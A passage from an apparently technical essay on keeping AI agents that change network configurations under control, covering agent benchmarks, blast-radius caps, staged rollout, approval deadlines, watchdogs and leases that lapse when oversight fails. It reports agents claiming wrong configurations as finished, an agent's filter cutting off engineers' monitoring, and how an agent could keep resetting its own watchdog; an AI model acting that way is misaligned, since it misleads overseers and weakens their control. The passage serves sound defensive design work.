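Feedback cut the regression score by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to more cautious editing. That loss may be avoidable, since it reached a fix score of 49.1%, with regressions still at 1.3%, when it had both the verifier and the whole problem description from the start. GPT-5 mini gained nothing beyond 20 steps, and Qwen3.5-9B caused more regressions as its step limit rose.

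The test conditions favoured the agents, because the verifier they called ran the same check that produced their final score. It compared their work with requirements taken from the correct network, but an operator may have no correct copy during an outage. The benefit is therefore probably smaller in practice.

The agents could also submit their work regardless of what the verifier reported. An operator can have separate software reject any draft that breaks a requirement the network already meets. In this test, such a gate would have reduced the regression score to zero because both use the same check. It would also have rejected some partial repairs, and it would not catch errors that Batfish cannot predict.

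### Tests in emulated networks

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 configuration tasks in emulated networks of several routers, with a limit of 20 turns per task. The emulator runs router software on ordinary computers, so an agent can see the effects of its commands. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with extended reasoning switched off, passed 85.2% of the tasks. The lowest pass rate was 4.6%, for Qwen3-8B, also without extended reasoning.

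DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted a wrong configuration as finished in only 3.3% of runs. In about another 11%, it ran out of turns before it reached a correct configuration. On a live network, most of its failures would have been half-finished changes, and the operator would need a way to complete or undo them. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-8B submitted a wrong configuration as finished in 46% of runs, so software that relied on its reports of success would often have accepted a wrong configuration.

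The 85.2% is compatible with Cornetto's 25.5%. Liu and colleagues used newer models and adapted many of their tasks from manuals and tutorials, while Cornetto's tasks involve several hidden faults at once in networks that are often much larger. Liu and colleagues also tested only each task's stated requirements. They point out that a configuration could pass and still leak routes or cut a connection elsewhere, so the share of harmless changes may be lower than the pass rate.

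*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also measures the safety of an agent's actions at each step, since an agent that eventually restores service may have cut a working link along the way, which customers would have noticed. Agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old models, averaged between 13% and 38%. In one kind of failure, the agent assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes the routing task as six computers around a single router with no spare path, so the results provide little evidence about rerouting or convergence. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating success in an emulator as readiness for deployment.

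Some wrong changes start with a wrong diagnosis. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents NIKA, a test that covers only diagnosis. GPT-5 was 89.0% accurate at recognising that something was wrong, but only 68.7% accurate at locating the fault and 55.3% at identifying the cause. An agent with this accuracy that went straight from alarm to repair would often treat the wrong cause. *CTBench* (2026), a test on recorded data from telecoms equipment, likewise found current agents "far from reliable" at troubleshooting.

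These results change the fallback calculation in the last section. If 15% of an agent's 2,000 changes a year were bad, instead of 1%, the fallback would have to act 300 times a year rather than 20. A verifier that caught nine out of ten bad changes would reduce this to 30, still more than the original guess. But the 15% comes from test tasks and may be far too high for routine work.

### Limits on affected scope

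Because checks miss some bad changes, operators also limit how much of the network one change can harm. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such limits for agents that repair faults in a large cloud network. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, although the paper names the operator only as "a major cloud provider".

Four agents divide the work. The first classifies the incident, the second plans a repair, the third carries it out, and the fourth checks the result and triggers a rollback if the repair has failed. A separate authorization layer gives each agent its own identity and permissions, grades actions by risk from read-only to destructive, and confines each agent to certain data centres or types of device. It also limits how often an agent can act and how many devices it can affect at once.

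Before each repair, software identifies which services and customers a failed repair would affect. It also checks whether other devices could carry the load and whether other work in progress would make the damage worse. If the possible damage exceeds a set threshold, it blocks the repair and passes the incident to a person. In the E1 example, this check should have stopped the agent from installing its filter on E2, because E1 had already stopped responding and no other router could take over.

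Limiting the damage from a repeated mistake requires a cap on the rate of changes as well as on the size of each one. If an agent may change $n$ devices at a time, $r$ times an hour, and the operator needs $D$ hours to notice a fault and stop the agent, the mistake can reach up to $nrD$ devices. For example, an agent that changes one router every two minutes can misconfigure ten routers in 20 minutes.

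The agents in Malik's account earn authority in stages, from only suggesting actions to acting alone on approved types of incident. An agent automatically loses authority for a type of repair if too many repairs of that type fail within a set period, and the whole system can return to only suggesting actions if failures rise across all types. This demotion works best for frequent, small repairs, where a few failures do limited harm and quickly reveal a problem. Only a limit set beforehand helps with a rare change that could take down a region, because the first failure may be the disaster.

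Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents without human involvement for well-understood types of failure. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers, and no action exceeded its predicted scope. These results from a production network are encouraging, but they are self-reported. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents the agents handled or changes they rolled back, and it gives the length of the deployment only as "multiple months".

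A record of no serious harm is hard to judge without those counts. By the $3/p$ rule in the last section, 100 repairs without serious harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%. The 90% also covers only incident types that suited automation, since people still handled unfamiliar failures.

Other operators could use the design without relying on these figures. Bilal and colleagues propose writing such limits into an "operational assurance contract". The contract supplements the tools and gates that define each level of autonomy with the evidence the agent must gather, the budget for actions, the duties for rollout and rollback, and the records to keep.

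### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the network, checks the result, and only then continues to larger parts. The benefit is easy to estimate. Let $s_i$ be the share of the network that has the bad change during stage $i$, and $t_i$ the number of minutes that stage lasts before the next one begins or a rollback takes effect. If the change stops traffic wherever it is installed, the harm is

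$$H = \sum_i s_i\,t_i$$

in full-network minutes, where one unit equals a total outage of one minute.

Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to detect and remove a bad change. If the change goes to the whole network at once, the harm is 1 × 10 = 10 full-network minutes. If it goes first to 1% of the network, then to 10%, 50% and 100% at 15-minute intervals, the operator removes it during the first stage and the harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 full-network minutes, a hundredth as much.

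Slow detection removes much of this advantage. If the operator needs 40 minutes to detect the problem, the change passes through the first two stages and spends 10 minutes in the third, for a total of 0.01 × 15 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.65. Each stage has to last longer than the convergence time plus the monitoring delay, or the next stage begins before the results of the previous one are known.

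The first stage also has to resemble the rest of the network. A fault that affects only one model of router goes unnoticed until the rollout reaches that model. If a rollout finishes overnight and the change fails only under evening traffic, every router fails together. Some changes can't be staged one router at a time, because routers with old and new settings would choose conflicting paths and send packets in loops.

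In a small network, each stage covers a large share of the network. With only E1 and E2, the first stage is half of the region's edge. Staging would still have protected E2, as long as the rollout software waited for positive evidence that E1 was healthy before continuing.

The main drawback of staging is delay. In the four-stage schedule, the last half of the network waits 45 minutes for the change. If the change is a filter against an attack, the parts still waiting stay exposed for 0.99 × 15 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or about 36 full-network minutes. If the attack stops 1% of the traffic wherever the filter is missing, the delay loses about 0.36 full-network minutes of traffic each time the filter is correct, while staging saves 9.9 each time it is wrong. Staging then reduces the total loss if more than about 3.5% of such filters are bad. If the attack stops all the traffic, installing the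 filter everywhere at once loses less unless more than three quarters of such filters are bad. An operator can choose much shorter stages for emergencies, but should settle the schedule beforehand rather than leave it to an agent to decide during a suspected attack.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 that show what happens when changes are not rolled out in stages. On 18 November, its network failed to deliver much of its traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, another failure affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

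AI agents did not cause either outage. The November change was an ordinary automated update to a bot-detection classifier that uses machine learning, a form of AI. In December, the company changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability in React, a popular software framework. Both changes were urgent and reached data centres in hundreds of cities almost at once.

Cloudflare already staged its software releases. A new version went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the company could reverse it automatically if something looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these steps and went out through Quicksilver, a system that delivers a new setting to 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

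The December outage was equivalent to losing the whole network for 7 minutes (0.28 × 25), assuming the share of applications affected is a fair measure of the share of the network affected. If the change had first gone to a representative 1% of servers, and detection and repair had taken just as long, the equivalent would have been 0.07 minutes.

After the second outage, Cloudflare announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and put it ahead of all other work. The most important part was moving configuration changes onto the system that already handled software releases. In that system, the team responsible for a service defines in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the rollout proceeds, and what to do if it fails. The system checks the measurements at each step and starts a rollback if any of them indicates failure. Cloudflare also planned to remove obstacles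 that had kept staff from reaching their repair tools, a problem covered in the section on independent fallbacks.

The delivery system enforces the stages in this plan, so they apply to every change, whether an engineer, a script or an agent makes it. This is safer than instructing an agent to proceed gradually, because an agent with direct access to a system like Quicksilver could ignore or misread the instruction and push a change to most of the network in seconds.

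The November outage was also a kind of failure that a forwarding verifier would be unlikely to predict, because the fault lay in how a program handled its input, not in the routes. The update produced a corrupted file, and the program that read it crashed instead of falling back on tested default values. Updating a few servers first would probably have revealed the fault, because those servers would have crashed while the rest kept working.

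## Time limits on decisions, actions and approvals

Even a correct repair fails if it comes too late. As the section on machinery standards described, the designer of a press adds up the delays between the interruption of a light beam and the stopping of the tool. A network operator can similarly add up the delays between a fault and its repair, and compare the total with the longest tolerable delay.

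### A time budget for E1

If $T$ is the tolerable time, a repair restores service soon enough when

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{approve}} + t_{\text{execute}} + t_{\text{converge}} \le T$$

Detection lasts from the first lost traffic to the alarm. Decision is the time the agent takes to diagnose the problem and to draft and check a change. Approval is the wait for a person to approve the change, which is zero if the agent may act alone. Execution is the time the commit takes, and convergence follows.

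Suppose a wrong setting makes E1 drop customers' traffic while its management link still works. Detection takes 30 seconds, the agent's decision 90, execution 10 and convergence 60. Together these take 190 of the 300 seconds, leaving 110 seconds for human approval.

The operator has to enter slow-case times here, because a budget based on averages, with no slack, would be too short in roughly half of all incidents. The 110 seconds also apply only if the first repair works. If it doesn't, and the operator moves the traffic to E2 instead, it takes another 30 seconds to notice the failure, 10 to execute the move and 60 for the network to converge. For this second attempt to finish within the tolerable time, the operator can spend only 10 seconds approving the first.

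### How fast network control runs

Networks already contain many automatic control loops, and most are much faster than this. O-RAN, a set of specifications for mobile networks built with parts from different suppliers, sorts control programs by speed. Its near-real-time controller works within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes how this controller receives measurements from base stations and sends them commands over the E2 interface. A non-real-time controller works at intervals above a second and passes policies to the faster controller over the A1 interface. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) explains that for decisions in under 10 milliseconds, a program has to run inside the base station, close to the scheduler that shares out radio capacity.

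Neighbouring routers that use Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) exchange short messages many times a second. If they send one every 50 milliseconds and treat the link as dead after three missing messages, they detect a failure in about 150 milliseconds and can switch to a backup path. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes with each other, is slower. A router discards a neighbour's routes if it receives nothing from that neighbour for the length of the hold timer. The BGP standard suggests 90 seconds, and some manufacturers use 180.

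### How long language models take

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed seven models as they turned an operator's written request into a radio policy. The models' median times ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds, while sending the result over A1 and E2 took less than 25 milliseconds. The fastest hosted model, which picks from listed options instead of writing text, finished within a second on 99.8% of calls. Two of the three hosted language models did so on 17.9% and 0% of calls.

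Those times are for a single call, and an agent makes several. In a mobile core network, the agents in *Tool Use as Action* (2026) took 12.81 seconds on average to interpret a request, inspect the network, carry out the task and reply. Messages between the agents accounted for about a second of this.

Diagnosing an unknown fault takes far longer. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested on emulated networks needed minutes for each incident, without repairing anything:

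| Model | Average time per incident | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS:20B | 175.8 s | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 242.6 s | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 359.2 s | 55.3% |

The budget fails if any of these times replaces the 90 seconds assumed for E1. GPT-5 would exceed the whole tolerable time before anyone changed a setting. GPT-OSS:20B would leave 24 seconds for approval, but it would nearly always identify the wrong cause. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may be faster, so an operator should measure the current agent on the network's own faults before relying on a figure like 90 seconds.

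The time an agent needs also depends on how the problem is reported to it. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests agents on trouble tickets of varying quality. An agent made 13 tool calls when the ticket described a real fault correctly and 30 when the ticket gave no details. When nothing was wrong, agents tended to keep looking until they found something harmless to blame. Decisions therefore need a limit, and the operator has to choose what happens when the agent reaches it. In the repair tests by Asadli and colleagues, the software submitted whatever the agent had done when its 30 steps ran out. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but on a live network the system should discard an unfinished change and pass the incident to a person or a simpler fallback.

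Some small models are quick enough for faster loops. In *From Description to Detection* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B recognised a denial-of-service attack on a mobile network in 0.03 seconds on average, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, took 6.7 seconds. Two other small models were also fast but raised many false alarms. *EvoRIC* (2026) describes a small, specially trained model that selects radio settings in under a second. Each of these models does one narrow task and does not carry out the investigation that makes an agent useful for unfamiliar faults.

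For most loops, then, a general agent can only set the rules that faster software follows. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) recommends this division, in which language models plan over seconds to minutes and lightweight programs react within milliseconds.

| Loop or timer | Typical time | What a general agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| O-RAN real-time | Under 10 ms | Set policy only |
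| BFD | Often 150 ms to 1 s | Choose timers and backup paths in advance |
| O-RAN near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | Set policy; a small specialised model may act |
| O-RAN non-real-time | Over 1 s | Act directly, if its measured time fits the task |
| BGP hold timer | 90 or 180 s | Make a simple, prepared change before it expires; rarely diagnose a new fault |

Missing a loop's time limit does not always harm customers, and how much delay the service can tolerate matters more than the loop's nominal speed. Li and colleagues also simulated 21 radio cells. When a correct policy took effect after 5 seconds instead of 0.1, the share of time in which the affected users missed their service targets rose by 3.93 percentage points. But in the main scenario, none of the hosted language models did measurably worse than the fastest model, even those that almost always missed the one-second limit.

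### When many requests arrive together

A response time measured on one request at a time can be badly misleading, because a large fault sets off many alarms at once. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$, each occupies the agent for an average time $S$, and $c$ agents work in parallel, their load is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda S}{c}$$

Once $\rho$ exceeds 1, requests arrive faster than the agents can handle them and the queue keeps growing.

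*SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review by much the same group of researchers, tested this by changing routes in an emulated ring of eight routers, with a fixed half-second delay to represent the decision. All 300 changes took effect within a 10-second limit when made one at a time. The researchers then sent about five requests a second to a single queue and used the measured execution times to calculate when each change would take effect. Requests arrived about 2.5 times as fast as the agent could decide on them (5 × 0.5 = 2.5), so none met the limit, and the median time was almost four minutes. Few operators would see five route changes a second, but an agent that needs 90 seconds per decision is also overloaded if more than 40 requests arrive in an hour.

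The review covered 139 groups of papers on such systems. Fifty claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four of them supported this with matching measurements. Some of the other 46 systems may also be fast enough, but an operator can't tell from the papers.

### Limits on each action

A time budget sets how quickly the agent must act. Operators also need limits that stop the agent from acting too late, too often, or on old information. As with staged rollout, software separate from the agent should enforce these limits.

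**Command expiry.** Commands queued during an outage may no longer fit the network when they arrive. Each command should therefore have an expiry time, after which the software in front of the router discards it. E1's change has to start within 300 − 10 − 60 = 230 seconds of the fault. The agent finishes deciding at 120 seconds, so its command should be valid for 110 seconds. A later repair may still be worthwhile, but the agent should check the network again first.

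Expiry can also block a good repair. If the clock in front of E1 runs two minutes fast, every command that is valid for 110 seconds has already expired when it arrives. A plan of several commands might expire halfway through and leave the network with only some of the changes applied, so before starting a plan, the software should check that enough time remains to finish it.

**Observation age.** The second limit prevents the agent from acting on a network state that no longer exists. The software must measure age from when the device took the reading, because a frozen monitoring system can keep sending old readings without delay. In their radio tests, Li and colleagues instructed the models to ignore readings more than 10 seconds old, but instructions may not be enough. For the review, they gave one model contradictory observations and asked it where to run a service. It chose correctly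 in 50 of 120 cases, and in 11 of 120 when a newer observation had settled an older contradiction. Ordinary software can remove outdated readings before the model sees them.

In the E1 budget, the agent's first readings are 90 seconds old when it finishes deciding, and up to 200 seconds old after approval. Just before the commit, the software should therefore reread the few values that justify the change, and cancel it if they no longer justify it. Readings taken during the 60 seconds of convergence after a previous change are also unreliable.

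This limit can block repairs when customers most need them, because outages often interrupt monitoring. If E1 stops reporting, the agent has no reading recent enough to act on. An operator can treat missing data as a separate condition that allows only certain prepared actions, such as moving traffic to E2.

**Rate cap.** The previous section used a rate cap to limit how many devices a repeated mistake can reach. Capping how often an agent can change the same settings also stops it from acting again before the effects of its last change are visible. Without this cap, an agent might move traffic off a full link, read the counters before they update, and move more. It would then overload the link receiving the traffic and start moving traffic back.

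*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) bases the minimum wait between changes on the delay of the whole loop. The agents acted every 5 seconds, delivering a command took about a quarter of a second, and observing the result took about one second. The researchers rounded the total up to 7 seconds and chose a wait of 8. Their software would not start a test unless the wait was longer than the estimated delay.

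By the same calculation, the wait for E1 would be more than 190 seconds, so the agent could make only one such change within the tolerable time. If that change were wrong, the cap would prevent the agent from correcting it. The cap should therefore not apply to restoring the previous configuration or to a prepared fallback.

### Approval as a step with a deadline

E1 allows 110 seconds for an engineer to receive the alert, open the request, read it and answer. An engineer already watching the network might manage this, but one asleep at home probably would not.

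*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes how such a review could work. The paper is a draft for a research group linked to the IETF and is not a standard. An agent's configuration must first pass a format check. The operator then sees the agent's reasons, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. The operator can approve, reject, modify or defer the change, and people make the final decision on high-impact changes.

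Cui and colleagues do not set a deadline for the operator's answer or say what happens if the operator does not respond. The record format in their appendix includes the time of the operator's action, but not when the agent asked or when the request expires. It also does not include "defer" as a possible answer. An operator who adopts the format would need to add all of these.

If nobody answers an approval request by the deadline, the system should normally treat it as refused. In the E1 example, the agent's own filter can cut off the engineers' monitoring, so they may never see the next request. If the system took their silence as consent, the loss of oversight would give the agent more freedom. For the same reason, the system should not act on an approval that arrives after the deadline.

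Sometimes waiting does more harm than an unreviewed change. Suppose a fault stops a share $s$ of the traffic and a reviewer takes $w$ minutes to answer. Waiting then costs $sw$ full-network minutes. If the agent's change is bad with probability $p$, a bad change causes harm $H$, and the reviewer catches a fraction $q$ of bad changes, the review prevents an average harm of $pqH$. Waiting is better when

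$$s\,w < p\,q\,H$$

Suppose one change in 20 is bad, a bad change does as much harm as a 40-minute outage of the whole network, and the reviewer catches 80% of bad changes but takes 15 minutes to answer. Review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes of full outage per change, so waiting is better only if the existing fault stops less than about 11% of the traffic (1.6 ÷ 15).

### How carefully people review

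The 80% is the most doubtful number in that calculation. Cui and colleagues list review under time pressure as an open research problem, along with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. If only one change in 100 is bad, a reviewer may stop expecting mistakes. Similarly, doctors often dismiss half or more of the drug-safety warnings their software shows them, partly because so many are irrelevant. An operator can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by occasionally submitting a test request with a known error and using separate software to keep it from reaching the network. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

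Better explanations may help reviewers, but they take time to write and read. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system that advises security analysts, a recommendation appeared 6.33 seconds after the first warning, and the language model spent 60% of that time writing the explanation. A person takes longer than that to read it. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If more arrive, either requests expire or the reviewer starts to skim. An operator can avoid this by limiting how many requests an agent may submit.

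### Pre-approved actions

Engineers can also review an action before an incident, when they have time to think. They approve it along with the conditions for using it and the devices it may affect. For E1, the rule might be to move traffic to E2 if E1 has lost more than half of its customers' traffic for 30 seconds and E2 has enough spare capacity. The agent can request the action but can't alter it, and separate software checks the conditions. Detection, execution and convergence then take 30 + 10 + 60 = 100 seconds, with no time needed for a decision or an approval.

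A faulty sensor or an attacker could trigger such an action needlessly, so it should do little harm if used by mistake. Moving traffic to E2 unnecessarily makes the routers converge one extra time. Blocking a whole range of customer addresses, however, could cut off thousands of people, so that change should wait for a person's approval unless the rule limits the block to a few addresses and a short time.

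## Detecting a lost agent, link or overseer with watchdogs and leases

E1's time budget allowed 30 seconds to detect lost customer traffic. A lost agent can be harder to detect, because a crashed program cannot report its own crash and a router cannot send an alarm over a cut link. Software elsewhere must detect that an expected signal did not arrive, and the missing signal must trigger an automatic response.

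### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer triggers a fallback unless it receives a reset in time. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes the simplest kind, a chip that sits beside a processor and has its own clock. An engineer sets a timeout, and the chip starts counting when the program starts. While the program runs normally, it regularly sends a pulse that restarts the count. If the program hangs, the count reaches the timeout and the chip resets the processor, which should put the system in its safe state. The chip is separate because a fault in the processor could also stop a built-in watchdog.

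A simple watchdog misses a program that is stuck in a loop but still sends pulses. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor that sends pulses continuously at its clock speed. A windowed watchdog catches this because it treats early pulses as faults, as well as late ones. In Compliance's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes versions that count these errors and reset the processor only when they accumulate, so a program that is slightly late once can recover by itself.

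Correct timing doesn't show that the program ran the right steps. To check this, the program can record a marker after each routine and send the pulse only if all the markers are in the right order. IEC 61508 rates the share of faults detected as low for a simple watchdog, medium for a windowed one, and high for one that checks both timing and step order.

A challenge-response watchdog also requires the processor to calculate an answer. In one Analog Devices chip, the challenge is an eight-bit number. The processor shifts the bits one place to the left and fills the empty place with a 1 if an odd number of the original first, third, fourth and fifth bits were 1s, or with a 0 otherwise. For 10110010, the answer is 01100101. Texas Instruments' *TCAN1465-Q1, TCAN1469-Q1* (2024) describes a chip that requires a four-byte answer, with each byte in order and on time. A processor stuck in a loop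 is very unlikely to produce such answers by accident.

Network agents can use these designs with some changes. Supervising software can require a marker for each stage of a job, from reading the network's state to checking the result of the commit. Timeouts are harder to set, because a diagnosis can take minutes and its length varies with the fault. A single timeout long enough for the whole job would reveal a hang too late, so each model call and tool call needs its own shorter one. A challenge could ask the agent to diagnose a recorded fault with a known cause, but the fault would have to be easy. Even GPT-5 often named the wrong cause in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so hard faults would often trip the watchdog when the agent was working normally.

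### What a watchdog cannot detect

The agent that cut off E1 could have passed all these tests. It was running and following its procedure, and it could have answered a challenge correctly just before it committed the bad filter. A watchdog can show that a process is running and perhaps that it can still calculate, but not that its decisions are right.

For the same reason, the agent should not be the only thing that resets its watchdog. Programmers often put the heartbeat in a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program and may keep sending after the decision-making part has hung. If the agent can reset the watchdog by calling a tool, it can do so even after a harmful change.

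A separate program could be set to reset the watchdog only while the agent is making progress and test packets from outside the region get through E1. If the agent's filter dropped customers' packets, it would drop the test packets too, and the watchdog would time out even though the agent was still running. This program needs permissions that the agent cannot change.

The timer that detects a broken management link has to run on router E1 itself, because no outside command could reach the router once the link fails. If messages stop arriving for long enough, the timer expires and triggers the fallback, as happens with safety messages in a factory.

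### Heartbeats and false trips

Heartbeats sent over a network sometimes get lost, so a missing one doesn't prove that the sender has failed. Suppose an agent sends each router a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the network loses 1% of them independently, and the router's watchdog trips after three misses in a row. The probability that three particular heartbeats all go missing is

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$$

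A false trip therefore happens about once in a million heartbeats. At one heartbeat every 10 seconds, that is about once every 116 days, which seems acceptable for one router. But 1,000 routers should receive 8.64 million heartbeats a day, so the operator would have nearly nine false trips every day.

Waiting for a fourth miss reduces this to one false trip in about 12 days across all 1,000 routers, but it delays detection from 20–30 seconds after a failure to 30–40. The operator could instead send a heartbeat every 5 seconds and trip after six misses. This would keep the timeout at about 30 seconds, and by the same arithmetic the 1,000 routers would have one false trip in about 158 years.

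That figure is unrealistic because real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a link is congested or routes are converging. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats, sent every 10 seconds, but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. One heartbeat in 200 then starts a burst, and a quarter of the bursts last three or more heartbeats. Each router would have a false trip every 800 heartbeats, or about every 2.2 hours, and the 1,000 routers would have 10,800 a day. Waiting for a fourth miss would only halve that number.

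If the agent's host loses its connection, all 1,000 routers can also stop receiving heartbeats at once. If they all respond by moving their traffic elsewhere, a harmless failure becomes an outage. Software that monitors the whole network should limit how many routers may respond to a watchdog trip at the same time, although this limit would also slow the response to a real failure of the same size.

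An adaptive failure detector sets the timeout from the recent pattern of arrivals instead of using a fixed number. One widely used design, the phi accrual detector, expresses the current silence as a level of suspicion:

$$\varphi = -\log_{10} P(\text{the next heartbeat arrives later than now})$$

A value of 3 means that, judging by recent heartbeats, only one gap in 1,000 would last this long. The operator can set different thresholds for different actions, such as a low one for blocking new commits and a high one for moving traffic. On a link whose delays vary, this can avoid many of the false trips that a short fixed timeout would cause.

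The method still assumes that the next few minutes will resemble the last few, so a sudden burst of losses can cause a wrong result. On a link that slowly gets worse, the detector's timeout grows, and the operator has to cap it at the tolerable time. Detectors of this kind also cannot distinguish a dead agent from a cut cable. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes timeouts as "just a guess that something is wrong".

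### Leases and clock error

If the operator wrongly concludes that an agent has stopped running and starts a replacement, two agents can be in charge at once, and no stop command can reach the first if it is behind a broken link. With a lease, the first agent's permission ends at a set time, even if no message reaches it.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for workstations that keep local copies of files from a server. A lease on a file lasts a fixed time, say 10 seconds, unless the workstation renews it. Until the lease expires, the server does not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

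A shorter lease reduces this wait but needs more frequent renewal. On the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to 10% of its level without leases. Total server traffic was within 5% of the level with a permanent lease, so a longer lease would have reduced it only slightly more.

The holder cannot safely use the whole lease. If the server grants a term $t_s$, the holder can rely on

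$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (m_{\text{prop}} + 2m_{\text{proc}}) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $m_{\text{prop}}$ is the time the message takes to travel, $m_{\text{proc}}$ is the time to process it at each end, and $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between the clocks. If the message takes one second in total and the clocks may differ by two, a 60-second lease is good for 57 seconds.

Clock errors are dangerous only when they make the holder treat a lease as valid after it has expired on the server. This happens if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, while the opposite errors only cause extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton note that the clocks don't have to agree on the time of day if the lease is sent as a duration and the clocks' rates differ by no more than a known amount. Kleppmann warns that a computer's time-of-day clock can jump by minutes when corrected, so a lease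 timer should use a clock that only counts elapsed time.

A lease sent as a duration can last too long if the message arrives late. Suppose a 60-second renewal for the agent takes 90 seconds to reach E1, and E1 starts counting when it arrives. The agent could then write until 150 seconds after the grant. To prevent this, E1 can include a new random number in each renewal request, accept only a reply that contains the same number, and count the duration from when it sent the request.

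### Numbered write tokens

An agent can also check its own lease before it writes, but this is not enough. Kleppmann describes a program that obtains a lease, pauses until it has expired, and then writes anyway. Checking the lease just before the write doesn't prevent this, because the program may pause after the check or the network may delay the write. He cites a GitHub incident in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds. Long pauses are normal for a language-model agent, since a single model call can take longer than a short lease.

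His solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time someone obtains the lease. For example, the first holder gets token 33 and pauses. Its lease expires, and a second holder gets token 34 and writes. When the first holder resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage server rejects the write because it has already processed token 34. The server has to check the token because the paused program can't detect that its lease has expired.

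Some network protocols include such a check. *gNMI Support for Multiple Client Roles and Master Arbitration* (Chen, Shakir and colleagues, 2018) specifies one for gNMI, a protocol for configuring and monitoring network devices. The program in charge includes an "election ID" in every write. The device stores the highest ID it has received and refuses any write with a lower one. When a new program takes over, it immediately sends an empty write with a higher ID, which locks out its predecessor. OpenFlow, a protocol for controlling switches, has a similar rule, quoted in Pfaff's *ofproto*, but applies it only to messages that change a controller's role.

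An agent or old script that doesn't send an ID can bypass the gNMI check, because a device should still accept a write without arbitration data. An operator who depends on the check needs a gateway in front of the device to reject such writes.

Tokens also don't block the old holder's writes if no new holder appears. When oversight fails, nobody may be left to obtain token 34, so the agent's token 33 remains the highest and its writes stay valid. The device or gateway therefore has to enforce the lease's expiry as well.

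### Letting authority lapse when oversight is lost

An operator can use leases to supervise an AI agent, although Gray and Cheriton designed them for another purpose. The agent may always read the network's state, but it may commit changes only while it holds a lease that it cannot renew itself.

Suppose E1 enforces a 60-second lease and monitoring software renews it every 20 seconds. Before each renewal, the software checks that its router readings are recent and sends a test command to confirm that the stop control works. If the engineers' dashboard freezes because new readings have stopped arriving, the renewals stop and E1 rejects further commits within about a minute. The agent's session may remain open, but the agent can only read.

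A monitor can keep working when nobody is watching it. For low-risk changes the monitor's renewal may be enough, but for larger ones the operator can also require a person to renew the agent's authority. Nobody can do this every minute, so the person's lease might last an hour. An agent that changes one router every two minutes could then change 30 routers after the engineer loses contact, compared with at most one under the 60-second lease. Engineers may also start pressing a renewal button out of habit, so it would be better to renew the lease when they do something that requires attention, such as deciding on a change the agent has proposed.

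The EU Machinery Regulation's similar rule for unsupervised mobile machines stops the whole machine, but a lapsed lease only blocks new changes and leaves the routers forwarding. A false lapse usually causes only some delay, so the operator can use a short lease. A lapse in the middle of a job does more harm, so before the agent starts, the software should check that enough time remains or that renewal is working. Whether E1 keeps its settings or returns to earlier ones after a lapse is a separate decision.

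### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a delayed program overwrote newer settings with old ones and made the DynamoDB database service unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The program was ordinary automation, not an AI agent. Customers and many of AWS's own services depended on DynamoDB.

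To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the address of one of the machines that share the traffic. AWS updates the DNS records automatically. A component called the Planner regularly produces a new plan that lists the machines and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the plans, so that updates continue if one location fails.

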